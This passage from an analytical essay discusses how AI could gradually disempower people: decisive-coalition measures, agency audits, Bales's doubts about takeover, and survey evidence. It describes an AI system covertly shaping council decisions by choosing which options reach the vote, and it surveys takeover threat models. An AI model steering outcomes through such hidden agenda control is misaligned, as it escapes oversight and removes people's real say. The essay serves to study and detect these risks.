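Moon and Boudreaux propose measuring how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the smallest ones are, and who belongs to them. In the second row, fewer people can decide. In the third row, three councillors who agree can no longer decide without a fourth councillor or an AI system, and 30 of the 35 smallest decisive coalitions include at least one AI system.

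The fourth row looks like the first, but the AI may be choosing the result. Suppose the town can afford one of three projects. Two councillors prefer the library to the pool and the pool to the roads. Two others prefer the pool to the roads and the roads to the library. The fifth prefers the roads to the library and the library to the pool. The library beats the pool by three votes to two, and the pool beats the roads by four to one. But the roads beat the library by three to two.

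So any of the three can win, depending on which two reach the vote. Every councillor votes freely and the majority always gets its way, so the minutes would show nothing unusual. Agenda control matters even when preferences don't run in a circle like this, because a project that would beat all the others can't win if it never reaches the list.

Boudreaux told RAND that agenda control would be "practically invisible", because people wouldn't know about the options the AI had left out. An empty seat or an AI's vote is much easier to see. To detect agenda control, researchers would have to count coalitions over all the options that could have reached the vote. An auditor could also add a few rejected proposals to the list of options at random. If councillors often chose them, the AI had been deciding more than anyone realized by selecting the options.

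The model also has an end state, in which a single smallest coalition can decide every question. This could describe a human dictator as well as an AI system, so the composition of the coalition matters as much as the number. Moon and Boudreaux recommend tracking this composition over many years, because individual changes may not look alarming. They also want policymakers to consider minimum levels of human participation in areas such as democratic government and military decisions. Organizations, they recommend, should check whether they could still restore human decision-making.

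### Telling help from disempowerment

Existing tests of AI models measure dangerous abilities, such as helping with a cyberattack, but not how using a model affects people's decision-making. Boudreaux told RAND in June 2026 that he and Moon were developing agency audits to measure this. He would look at trends in how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision a system handles.

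None of these measures shows by itself whether people are gaining or losing control. Suppose doctors at each of three hospitals override 2 per cent of an AI system's diagnoses. At the first, the doctors check the diagnoses carefully and find few errors. At the second, they have only four minutes for each patient. At the third, they have plenty of time but are too out of practice to spot a mistake. An auditor could identify the second hospital by measuring the time doctors have for each patient, but to tell the first from the third, the auditor would have to put wrong diagnoses into practice cases and see which doctors caught them.

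Even the third hospital's patients might be better off if the system makes fewer errors than the doctors used to. An audit could show that the doctors had lost the ability to check the system, but the hospital would still have to decide how much that ability was worth.

Boudreaux has the same difficulty with his own use of AI. He says his agency has grown in many ways because he can now build apps and simulations he never expected to manage. But he worries that he will accept whatever a model gives him, so he writes down his own ideas before asking it anything. He also treats convenience as a possible warning sign. That may be a sensible habit, but convenience would be a poor test for an audit because useful tools are convenient too.

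*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that people don't have to supervise every action to have meaningful agency, but they must be able, through suitable institutions, to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and change the arrangements under which AI operates. The paper separates how much influence people have now from the chance that they will lose it for good. A council that leaves every budget to an AI assistant has little influence now, but it can recover if it can dismiss the assistant and still employs people who know how to write a budget. A council that makes most decisions itself may be at greater risk of permanent loss if its last budget officer is about to retire.

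### Rivals, dissenters and records

If the argument is right, the signals for correction weaken, but they don't necessarily disappear, because somebody may gain by drawing attention to the loss. Competition protects people best when a rival can profit from their discontent. For example, an opposition candidate can campaign on giving residents back their say, and a software company can advertise an assistant that shows what its competitor's leaves out. But competing systems may all push people the same way if they all earn more from contented users.

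Some people will also refuse to adapt. In Kuran's example of protest, one slightly braver person was enough to bring nine out of ten into the street, because most of the others were hiding what they wanted. If the others had really lost interest, dissenters would have to persuade them as well as encourage them.

Lukes quotes the political scientist Adam Przeworski's view that a few people can be mistaken but that "delusions cannot be perpetuated on a mass scale". Przeworski thinks wage earners consent to capitalism because they gain enough from it, and that their consent has limits. If he is right, people would withdraw support from an AI-run economy once it stopped serving them. But they could support it without being deluded while it made them richer, and by the time it stopped doing so, withdrawing support might no longer have much effect.

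Records and comparisons with other places may be the best protection against shifting baselines. Old minutes could show a new councillor how many proposals her predecessors wrote, just as East Chicago's law showed that a steel town could clean its air. But someone has to look, and if an AI system searches the minutes for her, what it chooses to show her matters. Comparison would also be less useful if every country gave up the same powers around the same time. A few towns or countries that changed more slowly could be valuable to the rest, even if they were less efficient.

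### Bales on radical disempowerment

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales doubts that anyone has shown that radical disempowerment is likely. He separates three kinds of loss. AI systems could control people illegitimately, deprive them of what they need to build good lives, or replace them in making the decisions that shape civilization.

One of his main points is that AI could gain power without people losing any. If a researcher finds a cure for cancer, she becomes richer and her patients can do more too. So growth in AI's abilities doesn't by itself show that people can do less.

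Bales argues that the extreme outcomes depend on strong assumptions. The systems would need goals so far-reaching that more resources would always help achieve them. They might also have to be strong enough to control people yet weak enough to need their labour or be threatened by their resistance, and they might have to gain more from force than from trade. If several systems competed, people might ally with some against others. He considers the existing arguments for these assumptions speculative and the question unsettled.

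Bales's doubts concern takeover, in which AI systems actively seize power. The argument in this section does not depend on AI systems seeking power. Bales sets aside cases in which widespread use of AI makes the world too complex for people to steer. He also notes that many systems with modest goals might together push people out of decisions without aiming to, but he leaves this for others to study. He mentions Lukes's kind of power only briefly, saying that AI that shaped human preferences would raise similar issues. He gives good reasons to doubt a confident prediction of takeover, but a slow, unintended loss of power could happen even if all his doubts were justified.

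### Worry and contentment

The experts in Pew Research Center's *The Future of Human Agency* (2023) agreed that companies and governments would expand the role of AI in useful ways, but they were split over how much control people would keep over essential decisions. Many worried that people would become less able to control their own choices. If people were already losing power and adapting to it, they should feel fairly calm about AI, and these experts did not.

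Their opinions don't look like contentment, but experts on AI are unlikely to be typical. They were also predicting the future, and a person can expect a loss without having suffered one.

Widespread public worry would be evidence against the second premise, since people whose standards had fallen completely would see nothing to worry about. It would be weaker evidence that the public still had power, because people often worry most about things they can't influence. People can also worry about AI in general while being content with their own assistants. For example, the councillor might tell an interviewer that AI is taking over the country and still be pleased that her assistant has finished her budget.

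A useful survey would therefore ask separately whether people worry about AI in society, whether they are satisfied with the systems they use, how much say they have over where AI is used in their lives, and how much say they want. People who reported having little say and strongly wanted more would have noticed a lack of control and minded it. Those who had little say and little wish for more might have adapted to the lack of control, or they might have sensibly delegated things they never cared about. Researchers could survey the same people every year and also ask what they had tried to change and whether they succeeded. They could then see whether the wish for control faded after repeated failures or in people who had never tried.
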